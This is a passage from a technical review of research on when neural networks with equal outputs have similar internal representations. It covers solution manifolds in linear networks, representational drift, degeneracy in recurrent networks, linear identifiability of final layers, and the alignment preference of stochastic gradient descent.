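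Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its similarity matrix, and task-agnostic if the matrix depends on which weights the network has. The name "task-specific" is slightly misleading, because the similarity matrix of a minimum weight-norm solution reflects how the inputs are coded as well as the task.

### An elephant in the hidden layer

To show how freely representations can vary in the task-agnostic types, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items arranged in a tree of categories. A pea, for example, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. Each item was input as a random list of 16 numbers, and the 31 outputs indicated which categories it belonged to. The hidden layer had 16 units, so its activations on the 16 items formed a 16-by-16 table. The researchers found a least-squares solution in which this table, viewed as an image, shows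 an elephant.

This is possible because W₁ can turn 16 linearly independent inputs into any table of activations. A suitable W₂ then exists as long as the targets are still weighted sums of the hidden activations. The elephant's similarity matrix has plenty of visible structure, but that structure is unrelated to the tree.

The activations in the minimum representation-norm solution look like noise, but their similarity matrix clearly shows the tree, with items closer together in the tree being more similar. The similarity matrix for the minimum weight-norm solution mixes the tree with accidental resemblances between the random inputs. In a shorter version of the paper, Braun and colleagues describe the tree as only weakly preserved in this solution. Judging by the activations alone would therefore understate the tree structure in the first solution and overstate it in the second.

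### Similarity scores on a random walk

Braun and colleagues then measured how similarity scores change as networks take a random walk on the solution manifold. For least-squares solutions, each step made a small random change to the weights, then returned them to the manifold by gradient descent and a correction. For the minimum-norm types, each step varied the free parts of the formula. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and they fitted four random training examples. The comparisons included pairs of networks with the same function and pairs with different functions.

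Linear predictivity, measured by R², depended mainly on the type of solution. On average, R² was slightly higher between networks with the same function than between networks with different functions. Among networks with different functions, it was highest when the predicting layer came from a least-squares solution. Among networks with the same function, it was lowest when a task-specific layer predicted a task-agnostic one. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore score higher than two that compute the same function.

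The reason is the number of independent directions each layer's activity spans. A typical least-squares layer keeps all four inputs linearly independent, so a regression from it can reproduce any other layer's activity on those inputs. Kornblith and colleagues pointed out this problem for layers with as many units as inputs. A task-specific layer here has only two directions, one for each output.

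RSA with Euclidean distances gave perfect, constant correlations between task-specific solutions of the same type and function. The correlation between a minimum weight-norm and a minimum representation-norm solution of the same function was constant but imperfect. When either network was task-agnostic, the correlation rose and fell during the walk, whether or not the functions matched. Some of this variation comes from the small size of the example, since four inputs have only six distances between them, but the distances do change while the outputs stay the same.

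Another test used a linear decoder trained at the start of the walk to read the targets from the hidden layer. The decoder's error rose quickly as the walk went on, although the network's output never changed. Neuroscientists have observed similar "representational drift" in animals, where the neural activity for a stimulus changes over days or weeks while perception and behaviour seem stable. The simulation shows that such drift need not mean the function has changed.

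This analysis does not show how often trained networks end up in the task-agnostic regions, because it makes no assumptions about training, and gradient descent is more likely to reach some solutions than others.

### Which kinds of robustness restrict the hidden layer

Task-specific representations might still be common if they had some practical advantage, but lower error on new data is not one. The error on any dataset depends only on the product W₂W₁, which can be factored in many ways. Braun and colleagues derived the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset and found that minimizing this error affects only how the network responds to directions unobserved in the first. The similarity matrix on the training inputs can vary as much as before.

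Robustness to input noise turns out the same way. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to every input number, the expected loss is

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant

The least-squares solutions are the only ones that minimise this. In the three-weight network, ‖W₂W₁‖² is 1 + (w₂v)². With w₁ = w₂ = 1, it equals 1 for v = 0 and 26 for v = 5, so input noise is a good reason to prefer v = 0. But input noise gives no reason to prefer w₁ = 1 to w₁ = 10, as long as w₁w₂ = 1. The elephant network is as robust to input noise as any network that fits its data.

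Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs each layer separately. In the network with one hidden unit, input 1 and target 1, suppose w₁ and w₂ each receive independent noise with variance σ². The error is then

(w₂ + ε₂)(w₁ + ε₁) − 1 = w₂ε₁ + w₁ε₂ + ε₁ε₂

and its expected square is σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴. The cost w₁² + w₂² is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the expected squared error is about 0.0002 for the first network and 0.01 for the second. Among all weights with w₁w₂ = 1, the cost is lowest when both are 1 or both are −1, so the most robust network always has hidden activity of size 1.

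For wider networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the corresponding cost is ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² if one scales the noise in each layer suitably. The minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this same quantity, so robustness to weight noise requires a task-specific representation. For network A, the cost is 4 + 1 = 5, which falls to 4 if one divides the incoming weights by √2 and multiplies the outgoing weight by √2. For network B, it is 4 + 4 = 8, and no rescaling of the whole layer lowers it. Scaling the noise differently would change the overall size of the best similarity matrix but not its pattern, so it would not affect CKA.

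With noise in both the inputs and the weights, the best solutions are again task-specific, at least for whitened inputs. For other inputs, the result depends on their statistics, and the paper gives no general formula.

The theorem concerns networks that are as robust as possible. If a network is only quite robust, its representation can still vary somewhat. With w₁ = 1.1 and w₂ = 1/1.1, for example, the hidden activity is 10% larger than at the optimum, but the quantity being minimized is only about 2% higher. Large departures like network B's increase it much more.

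### Changing the inside of a ReLU network

Nobody has a comparable formula for all the solutions of an ordinary nonlinear network. Braun and colleagues instead trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, and then altered the trained networks. They started training from small weights, which tends to produce task-specific representations.

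In their most striking example, they changed the weights until the activations on 1,024 training images, drawn as one picture, showed two elephants. They required only that the predicted digit stay the same for every training image, so the scores behind the predictions could change, and so could the predictions for other images.

Other changes leave the scores themselves exactly as they were. Besides rescaling units, Braun and colleagues used three:

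- A nuisance unit has arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It contributes nothing to the output, but its activity is part of the representation.
- Duplication adds a copy of a unit and halves the outgoing weights of both.
- A null-space change alters the incoming weights only along unobserved directions, such as a corner pixel that is black in every training image.

Rescaling, nuisance units and duplication preserve the output on every input, but a null-space change preserves it only on inputs with no component in the unobserved directions. A null-space change also leaves the hidden activity on the training images unchanged, so comparing representations on those images cannot detect it.

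The exact changes were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic, though some affect it more than others. Duplicating every unit doubles every entry of the matrix, which does not affect CKA, while a few very active nuisance units can dominate the matrix.

The noise tests used networks trained from eight random starts. Without noise, none of the changes increased the test error. With input noise, only the null-space changes increased it, because the noise brightened pixels that had always been black. With weight noise, the null-space changes did not increase the error, but rescaled networks and those with added units deteriorated faster than the originals. Networks with duplicated units deteriorated more slowly than those with nuisance units.

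For example, the one-unit network with w₁ = w₂ = 1 has a loss of 2 under weight noise. Splitting the unit into two copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1/2, raises the loss to 2.5. Adding a nuisance unit with an incoming weight of 5 to the original network raises it to 27, because noise makes the nuisance unit's outgoing weight nonzero and its activity then affects the output.

The linear theory is therefore right about these four kinds of change. But ReLU networks that are robust to weight noise may not all have the same similarity matrix, because there may be other ways for two ReLU networks to produce the same outputs.

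### Two networks that draw the same skull

Braun and colleagues constructed their elephants deliberately. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more natural example, comparing networks that draw the same picture but were produced in very different ways.

Each network takes the position of a pixel, including its distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces an image, which is a complete record of the network's behaviour at that resolution. Plotting a hidden unit's activity at every position also produces an image.

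The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks behind the chosen images, changing both their weights and their connections. Nobody set out to make a particular image, but after many generations one line of networks produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into a standard layered form that performs the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layered design from random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels, and the two skulls look identical.

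The evolved and trained networks differ in their hidden units. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, and the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, with fine patterns unrelated to the skull. Varying one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and varying another makes the skull wink. Varying single weights in the trained network distorts the image without any recognisable pattern. The results are similar for images of a butterfly and an apple.

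Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute information that could be computed once and shared, such as the shape of both halves of the skull. It is entangled because features that could vary independently, such as the apple's stem and body, change together. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

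The trained network might contain the same tidy features in a rotated form, since single units have no special status in many networks. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the principal components of each layer, which looked a little more orderly than the single units but much less orderly than the evolved network. They also varied the weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the layer is rotated. The evolved network's skull image still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's still distorted. They concede that principal components are only one of many possible rotations.

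Another objection concerns the networks' unusual mixture of activation functions, which includes sines and bell curves, but networks with only ReLU units were also disorganised. Kumar and colleagues selected the published examples of varied weights, but they say they tried to show both networks at their best, and they released the full set.

The cause of the difference is harder to determine. The evolved skull is a notable find from among thousands of images, and the people who selected its ancestors probably liked symmetry. The layered design also came from the evolved network, so it was certain to allow a tidy solution. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original, sparser design by gradient descent, all three attempts failed to reproduce the skull. They also cite an older experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced much more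 bloated networks than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

The three pairs show that networks nobody designed by hand can produce the same outputs with very different internal organisations. They don't show how much two gradient-trained networks differ from each other, which is the usual question when someone compares training runs. Tidiness was also judged by eye, and a similarity score might not match that judgement.

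Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. That could mean its arithmetic had become unified, or just that its separate pieces covered more cases. Outputs alone can't distinguish the two, and they leave the question open.

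### Thousands of recurrent networks on the same tasks

The best evidence about variation between ordinary training runs comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. At each step, the hidden units receive the new input and their own previous activity. Neuroscientists train these networks on simple tasks to model brain circuits, often assuming that one trained network is typical of the rest.

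*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) showed that networks trained on the same task fell into a few types. The differences often became visible only when the networks had to extrapolate beyond their training data. In a network with two units, the paper traced the type of solution back to the initial weights.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a larger scale, with 3,400 networks. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for differences between networks that perform a task equally well. For each setting, they trained 50 networks from different random starts and stopped shortly after the training error fell below a threshold. The networks had 128 hidden units by default.

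| Task | What the network must do | Mean squared error at which training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | Remember the last nonzero input on each channel | 0.001 |
| Delayed discrimination | Say which of two pulses, separated by a delay, was larger | 0.01 |
| Sine wave generation | Produce a wave of a given frequency | 0.05 |
| Path integration | Track a position from speed and direction | 0.05 |

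These networks fit their training data well but not perfectly. A sine wave between −1 and 1 has a variance of 0.5, so an error of 0.05 leaves about a tenth of that variance unexplained. Some of the differences between the sine wave networks may therefore come from differences in the remaining error.

Huang and colleagues measured degeneracy in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or the delays used in training and calculated how much the networks' errors varied. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after finding the best reordering of the units. For dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis, which adds dimensions to each network's data, fits a linear rule that predicts the next hidden state from the current one, and measures how far apart two networks' rules are after the best rotation. This method compares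 how activity changes over time, which comparing activity patterns can miss.

They varied task difficulty, network width, penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights, and the strength of feature learning. They made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. The strength of feature learning is how much training changes the hidden activity, instead of leaving the network to rely on the random features it started with. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary with the same title, give the direction of each effect.

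| Increase in | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | fall | rise | fall |
| Feature learning | fall | rise | rise |
| Width, with feature learning held constant | fall | fall | fall |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | fall | fall | fall |

The first row supports the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions. The increase in weight differences should be interpreted cautiously. Huang and Rajan attribute it partly to weights moving further from their starting values during training, and two sets of weights can be further apart simply because both are larger. The weight measure also misses a symmetry of the tanh units in these networks. Reversing the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but reordering units can't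 undo the reversal. Two networks can therefore have a large weight distance and still compute the same thing in the same way.

The second row is more surprising. With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics on the training task became more alike, but their performance on longer trials became less alike. Huang and Rajan suggest that strong feature learning makes networks overfit the training conditions.

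These results also depend on the measure. Huang and colleagues compared the networks with SVCCA as well, and found that the four factors didn't affect representational similarity the same way they affected dynamics. The finding that wider networks are more alike therefore applies to the three measures in the table, and may not hold for CKA or SVCCA.

Even separate training runs may find only a small share of the possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains one network after another and penalises each for activity that a linear regression can predict from the earlier ones. The later networks solved the same tasks, but tended to store information in patterns of activity that changed throughout the trial rather than in a stable pattern. Some did better than the standard solutions on difficult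 new conditions. Ordinary training had apparently missed these solutions because it favours simpler ones.

Some features recur across runs. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several different internal structures, but the group of units that produced the slow theta rhythm remained fairly independent of the others in most runs. Averaging everything into one similarity score could hide such a shared feature.

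### When low activity and robustness conflict

In Braun and colleagues' feedforward networks, the solutions most robust to weight noise also keep hidden activity low. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that this doesn't hold for memory in recurrent networks. It studies a linear network that receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. The network does this perfectly for every z if its weights satisfy a single equation, so the solution manifold is very large.

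Minimizing the weights gives a solution in which one pattern of activity stores the number throughout the delay. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a similar solution. Minimizing the total activity instead gives a solution in which the signal starts out tiny, passes along a chain of many patterns and grows just in time for the output. With N units, the total activity can be as low as about πτ/N, so a longer chain needs less activity.

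That amplification also applies to noise. When Qian and Pehlevan added random disturbances to the hidden activity, the networks with the least total activity were the most sensitive. This noise is in the activity, whereas Braun and colleagues' theorem concerns noise in the weights. A preference for "efficient" networks therefore won't necessarily push them all towards the same representation. The outcome depends on whether the weights or the activity must be small.

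The low-activity solutions are also a problem for measures that weight directions by their variance. Qian and Pehlevan disturbed each pattern of activity in turn and calculated the effect on the output. In these networks, the patterns with the most variance were not the most influential during the delay. CKA would mostly compare the high-variance patterns, so it could rate two such networks as nearly identical even if they differed in the small signals that carry the memory.

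## Finding out when equal outputs imply similar representations

In general, networks with equal outputs can have very different hidden layers, as the elephant network shows. The last hidden layer is much more constrained in a classifier or language model with many possible labels, because the output probabilities can contain enough information to reconstruct that layer up to a linear map. Training can also make representations similar. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few randomly chosen examples at a time, tends to reach certain solutions, and in one type of linear network these all have matching representations.

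### Reading the last layer from the probabilities

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if a model's output distribution determines it. The weights of a neural network are not identifiable, since reordering the units changes the weights but not the outputs. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved that the final representation of many models is nevertheless identifiable up to a linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly adapted version with a short proof.

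The models in question calculate the probability of label y for input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The embedding f(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer, a list of M numbers. The unembedding g(y) is the list of M outgoing weights for label y, and the dot product of the two is the logit. GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and many image classifiers have this form. In a language model the labels are the tokens that could come next.

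The theorem requires a "diversity condition". When the unembedding of a reference label y₀ is subtracted from those of the other labels, at least M of the differences must be linearly independent, so that they span the M-dimensional last hidden layer. This requires at least M + 1 labels. The embeddings of the inputs must also meet the same independence requirement. GPT-2 probably satisfies the condition, because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer units in its last layer. A ten-class image classifier can satisfy it only if its last hidden layer has nine units or fewer, so the usual ResNet18, which has 512, does not.

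Now suppose two models with M units each give the same probabilities for every label and input, and the first satisfies the condition. Then a single invertible matrix A turns one representation into the other:

f(x) = A f′(x) for every x

The proof starts from the log-odds of label yᵢ against the reference label:

log p(yᵢ | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(yᵢ) − g(y₀))

The denominator is the same for both labels, so it cancels. The second model has the same probabilities and therefore the same log-odds, which gives one equation per label. Collecting M independent differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences as the columns of L′, we get

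Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

The diversity condition makes L invertible, so f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x). The matrix A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every input, and the diversity of the inputs guarantees that A is invertible.

Each log-odds measures the hidden layer along one direction, so M independent measurements determine its M activations. This argument applies to each input separately, so if two networks agree exactly on a limited set of inputs, their representations of that set are linearly related, provided the set is diverse enough.

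Networks A and B compute the same function but don't satisfy the condition. Their single output depends on only one direction in B's four-unit layer, so activity in the other directions can vary without changing the output. Nuisance units can also vary freely, because their outgoing weights are all zero.

The elephant network has linear outputs, but the same algebra applies, and its 31 outputs measure all 16 hidden units. An invertible linear map therefore relates its hidden layer to that of the solution whose similarity matrix clearly shows the tree. Linear regression would predict either layer perfectly from the other, even though one has the tree's structure and the other has an elephant's. So the theorem guarantees high scores only on measures that ignore all invertible linear maps, such as CCA and linear predictivity, while CKA and Procrustes scores can still be low.

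The theorem also covers only the last hidden layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the corresponding question for earlier layers as an open problem. A linear relation between two learned representations also doesn't show that either captures the real factors behind the data. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) studies the separate question of when a network at the global minimum of its loss recovers those factors up to a simple transformation.

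### When the outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the practical question is whether nearly equal outputs imply nearly equivalent representations. The answer depends on how one measures "nearly". The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input it is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

and averaging over inputs gives a single number for the two networks. Each label's term carries a weight equal to its probability, so unlikely labels hardly count. If one network gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, the label adds only about 0.000014 to the divergence. But the log-odds differ by almost 14, and the theorem reconstructs the hidden layer from log-odds.

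Nielsen and colleagues use this gap to construct networks with nearly equal outputs and very different representations. A small example has two hidden units and four labels. Each label's unembedding has length ρ and points north, south, east or west. Each input's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its correct label's unembedding.

| Label | First network | Second network |
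|---|---|---|
| 1 | east | east |
| 2 | north | north |
| 3 | west | south |
| 4 | south | west |

In both networks, the correct label has a logit of ρ, two wrong labels have 0 and one has −ρ. The networks therefore give the correct label the same probability and have the same loss, 2 log(1 + e^−ρ). They differ only in which wrong label is least likely. For an input with label 1, the least likely label is 3 in the first network and 4 in the second.

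As ρ grows, the probabilities of the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the KL divergence. At ρ = 12, the loss is about 0.000012 and the divergence about 0.00007. The embeddings don't change as ρ grows, and no linear map can turn one set into the other. A linear map that keeps east and north in place keeps every direction in place, so it can't swap west and south. With equally many inputs per label, CCA and CKA are both 0.5 however large ρ becomes.

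Rearranging more labels makes the match worse. Nielsen and colleagues spaced unembeddings evenly around a circle, permuted the labels together with their clusters of embeddings, and then lengthened the unembeddings:

| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
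| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude while the correlation stays at about 0.001 (a value of 1 would mean the representations were linearly equivalent). Nielsen and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any positive limit on the divergence, as long as the layer has at least two units and there are at least M + 1 labels.

As a corollary, if each distinct training input has only one label, two classifiers can both have cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero on the training data while their representations remain far from linearly equivalent. Exact equality of outputs would rule this out, but cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a low loss doesn't guarantee equal outputs.

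Lengthening the unembeddings also resembles what Prieto and colleagues observed late in training, when updates mostly scale up the logits. If two networks already agree on every training label, scaling up their logits will make their probabilities more alike without making their representations more alike. A falling KL divergence late in training is therefore weak evidence that the networks' representations are converging.

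### A distance that counts unlikely labels

Nielsen and colleagues propose another way to compare outputs, which they call the log-likelihood variance distance. It compares log-probabilities directly, without weighting them by probability. For each label y, let s(y) be the standard deviation, across inputs, of its log-odds against the reference label. The main term is the largest value, over labels, of

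SD over inputs of [ log p(y | x) / s(y) − log p′(y | x) / s′(y) ]

where s′(y) is the second network's value. The reference label's own log-probabilities go through the same comparison. A second term exchanges the roles of inputs and labels, and the distance is essentially the larger of the two. (Two further terms compare the standard deviations themselves. They make the distance a proper metric, but their weight in the experiments was only 0.00001.)

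If this distance is at most ε, a corresponding measure of representational dissimilarity is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of units in the layer. That measure is zero for linearly equivalent models and never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). This threshold is 0.25 for a layer of two units and 0.0005 for a layer of 1,000. In the constructed pairs above, the new distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply, so the bound correctly did not imply that the representations matched.

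The bound is a little less surprising than it sounds, because both sides of it come from the networks' outputs. The dissimilarity measure compares Lᵀf(x) with L′ᵀf′(x), which are the two networks' log-odds, rather than comparing f(x) and f′(x) directly. (It also compares the unembeddings in a similar way.) Comparing log-odds is legitimate because, with diverse labels, the log-odds determine the layer up to a linear map. This suggests that, in practice, for a model with diverse labels, comparing the log-probabilities of all the labels, including the very unlikely ones, shows much of what a linear comparison of the last layers would show.

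Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose, since the measured dissimilarity grows more slowly than the bound. The bound also requires a comparison over every label but one, and it still assumes the diversity condition. They cite a proof that a weaker, "extended-linear" relation holds when diversity fails, but their bound doesn't yet cover that case.

### Ten classes around a circle

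The existence of such pairs doesn't show that training produces them. To look for examples, Nielsen and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, each with only two units in its last hidden layer so that they could plot it. Images of the same class formed clusters arranged around the centre. Some classes were neighbours in all ten networks, such as cats and dogs, or automobiles and trucks, but other neighbours varied. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in five networks, while frogs lay between them in four others.

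One pair of networks closely resembles the construction above. The truck cluster lies between automobiles and ships in the first network, and between automobiles and horses in the second. The networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

This is good evidence that two networks can do equally well and still arrange the classes differently, but it doesn't test what happens when outputs are nearly identical. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than in the first row of the table above, so Nielsen and colleagues' description of the distributions as close is generous. The outputs were too far apart for the 2Mε bound to be informative. A test loss of 1.19 is equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 30% on every image. Training lasted 20,000 steps of 32 images,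 or about 13 passes over the data, and the paper doesn't present the networks as perfect fits.

The two-unit layer also matters, because ten clusters around a circle have an order, and different orders are usually not linearly equivalent. In nine or more dimensions, all ten clusters can be equidistant, and swapping two of them is then a reflection, which CCA, CKA and Procrustes all ignore. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks with three and five units in the last layer. Small differences in test loss sometimes came with large differences in representation, and vice versa, but five dimensions are still too few for ten equidistant clusters.

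### Wider networks are more alike

The same paper has a cleaner experiment on network width. The inputs were 20,000 random points in a plane. Nielsen and colleagues cut the plane into slices like a pie and gave each slice the same label as the one opposite, for 4, 6, 10 or 18 labels. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, followed by a two-unit representation, from 20 random starts each. They kept only networks with more than 90% accuracy.

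As width increased, both the log-likelihood variance distance and the representational dissimilarity fell on average and varied less between pairs of networks. The representation always had two units, so the change came from the layers before it. The two measures also rose and fell together at distances too large for the bound to be informative.

Wider networks may have more similar representations partly because they fit the data better. With six labels, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks passed the accuracy threshold, compared with all 20 of the widest. Among networks that pass, the wider ones may still be closer to the correct answers and therefore closer to each other. Separating the effect of width from that of fit would require comparing networks of different widths with the same training loss. The result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that wider recurrent networks have more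 similar dynamics, and with an earlier report by Roeder and colleagues that learned representations become closer to linearly equivalent as models and datasets grow.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) defines a form of identifiability that tolerates a small error, and reports that off-the-shelf pretrained models approximately satisfy it. It also shows that independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activities are as statistically independent as possible, can remove a remaining rotation, leaving only the order and sign of the units undetermined. The constructed pairs may therefore be a worst case that large models seldom come near, although the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that small ones can.

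### What stochastic gradient descent prefers

Braun and colleagues' formula does not show which solutions training is likely to reach. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) examines that question for a type of deep linear network. The title refers to the disputed hypothesis that large models converge on the same representations. The theorem, which comes from *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025), states that the solutions SGD tends to reach are perfectly aligned, meaning that their similarity matrices are equal apart from an overall factor.

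The network's output is

M_O W_D ⋯ W₂W₁ M_I x

Training changes the matrices W₁ to W_D. The outer matrices M_I and M_O are invertible and stay frozen, and they roughly represent the rest of a larger network. Two networks can differ in their frozen matrices, depths and widths. They can also receive the inputs in different codes, as long as an invertible linear map connects the codes. The targets are Vx + ε, where V is a fixed matrix and ε is random noise independent of the input that affects every direction of the output. Every layer must be at least as wide as the rank of V.

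Almost all the global minima of such a network are unaligned with those of another, because an invertible change like Q can be made between any two layers, and the loss alone does not distinguish between the resulting solutions.

SGD does have a reason, because it takes steps of finite size on random examples. To a first approximation, it behaves as if it were minimising

average loss + cη × average squared length of the gradient for one example

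where η is the learning rate and c is a constant. Ziyin and Chuang let η shrink towards zero. This leaves a simple rule: among the global minima, choose the one with the smallest average squared gradient.

For the one-unit network with output w₂w₁x and targets x + ε, the error at any solution with w₁w₂ = 1 comes only from the noise ε. The average squared gradient is then proportional to σ²(w₁² + w₂²), where σ² is the variance of ε. Apart from the factor σ², this is the same penalty that noise in the weights produced, so the same two solutions minimise it.

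An example needs at least two input directions to show why the preference for a small average squared gradient aligns different networks. Consider two networks, each with two hidden units, that must output two lengths in metres. The lengths are uncorrelated, with equal variance and equally noisy targets. The first network receives both lengths in metres, and the second receives the second length in centimetres. At the smallest average squared gradient, each hidden layer represents the two lengths equally strongly, so the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall scale factor, and the CKA between them is 1. If slight weight decay determines the weights instead, the second network's hidden layer represents the second length ten times as strongly as the first, and the CKA is only 0.71.

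The general proof follows the same logic. Ziyin and Chuang stretch the activity between two neighbouring layers and compensate in the next layer. This makes one layer's gradients larger and the other's smaller, and the total is lowest when the two balance. Because the noise is independent of the input, the balance condition separates into a part that depends on the hidden activity and a part that depends on the noise. This condition and the requirement that the whole network compute V determine the hidden activity up to rotation and scale. The result doesn't depend on the frozen matrices, the input code or the layer's number, so every hidden layer of one network is aligned with every hidden layer of the other, and with every other layer of its own network.

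### The preference disappears at zero loss

The theorem applies to networks with nonzero loss. Noise in the targets makes the minimum loss equal to the total variance of the noise, and the proof depends on this. If a network fits every target exactly, the error on each example is zero, and so is its gradient. The average squared gradient is then zero everywhere on the solution manifold, so the rule no longer distinguishes between solutions. In the one-unit example, setting σ² to zero makes this average zero for w₁ = 10 as well as for w₁ = 1.

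The preference may still act earlier in training, while errors remain, but the theorem doesn't cover that. It describes the minimum of an approximate objective, and Ziyin and Chuang suggest proving that SGD converges to this minimum as possible future work.

They also list other conditions under which alignment breaks:

| Condition | Why the networks no longer align |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients, so hidden layers depend on the input code |
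| Infinitely small training steps | Differences between layers at the start of training persist to the end |
| Different linear codes for the targets | The preferred hidden activity depends on the code |
| Errors that depend on the input | The balance condition no longer separates into two parts |
| Extra features in one network's data | The network may use features that the other never receives |
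| Training that ends at a saddle point | The network has learned only part of V |
| A preferred solution in a very sharply curved region | SGD becomes unstable there and stays away |

The second row is easy to check in the one-unit network. With infinitely small steps and no noise, w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training. A network that starts with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0 ends with w₁ at about 3.02 and w₂ at about 0.33, while one that starts with two equal positive weights ends with both at 1. Zero-loss networks trained with small steps are probably closer to this case than to the one the theorem covers. The third row was still an untested prediction when the paper appeared.

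Weight decay is less of a problem for ordinary comparisons than the table suggests. It prevents alignment between different layers and between networks with different input codes. But two linear networks with the same architecture and data still have the same similarity matrix at each layer if both reach Braun and colleagues' minimum weight-norm solutions. Comparing two random seeds would therefore show a perfect match either way.

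### Nonlinear networks

Nobody has proved the alignment theorem for nonlinear networks, but Ziyin and colleagues have a narrower result for ReLU layers. The gradient penalty prevents individual units from being rescaled freely, because at its minimum the gradients of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same average squared size. Adding weight decay leads to a compromise between balancing the gradients and balancing the weights. The units can still be reordered, and the result does not establish whether two ReLU networks have the same set of units.

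Their experiments go further than the theory. They trained pairs of six-layer networks on MNIST images, applying a different random linear transformation to the images for each network. They report that every pair of layers became aligned, in linear networks and in networks with tanh units, and that the layers matched each other much better than they matched the input. The alignment did not appear with weight decay. They argue that a nonlinear network with small enough weights is approximately linear, which would explain the tanh result but may not apply to networks with larger weights.

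The evidence is weaker for larger models. Ziyin and colleagues compared two vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, with 86 million and 300 million weights, and found clearly positive alignment that was stronger in later layers. This doesn't show that SGD's preference caused the alignment, since the models had also seen the same kind of photographs and learned the same labels. Ziyin and Chuang note that CKA between real models is sometimes only about 0.2. They treat perfect alignment as the default and departures from it as what needs explaining, which extrapolates far from a theorem about linear networks with noisy targets.

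Neural collapse can also make the last layers of image classifiers match more directly. In neural collapse, the last-layer activities of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, point out that any two fully collapsed networks must be aligned. They also found that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 stopped collapsing when they altered it so that its units were no longer interchangeable. Full collapse would give the last layers of two networks a CKA of 1 even if their earlier layers differed, because the similarity matrix would then depend only on which images share a label.

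## Subtracting the similarity that inputs and labels produce

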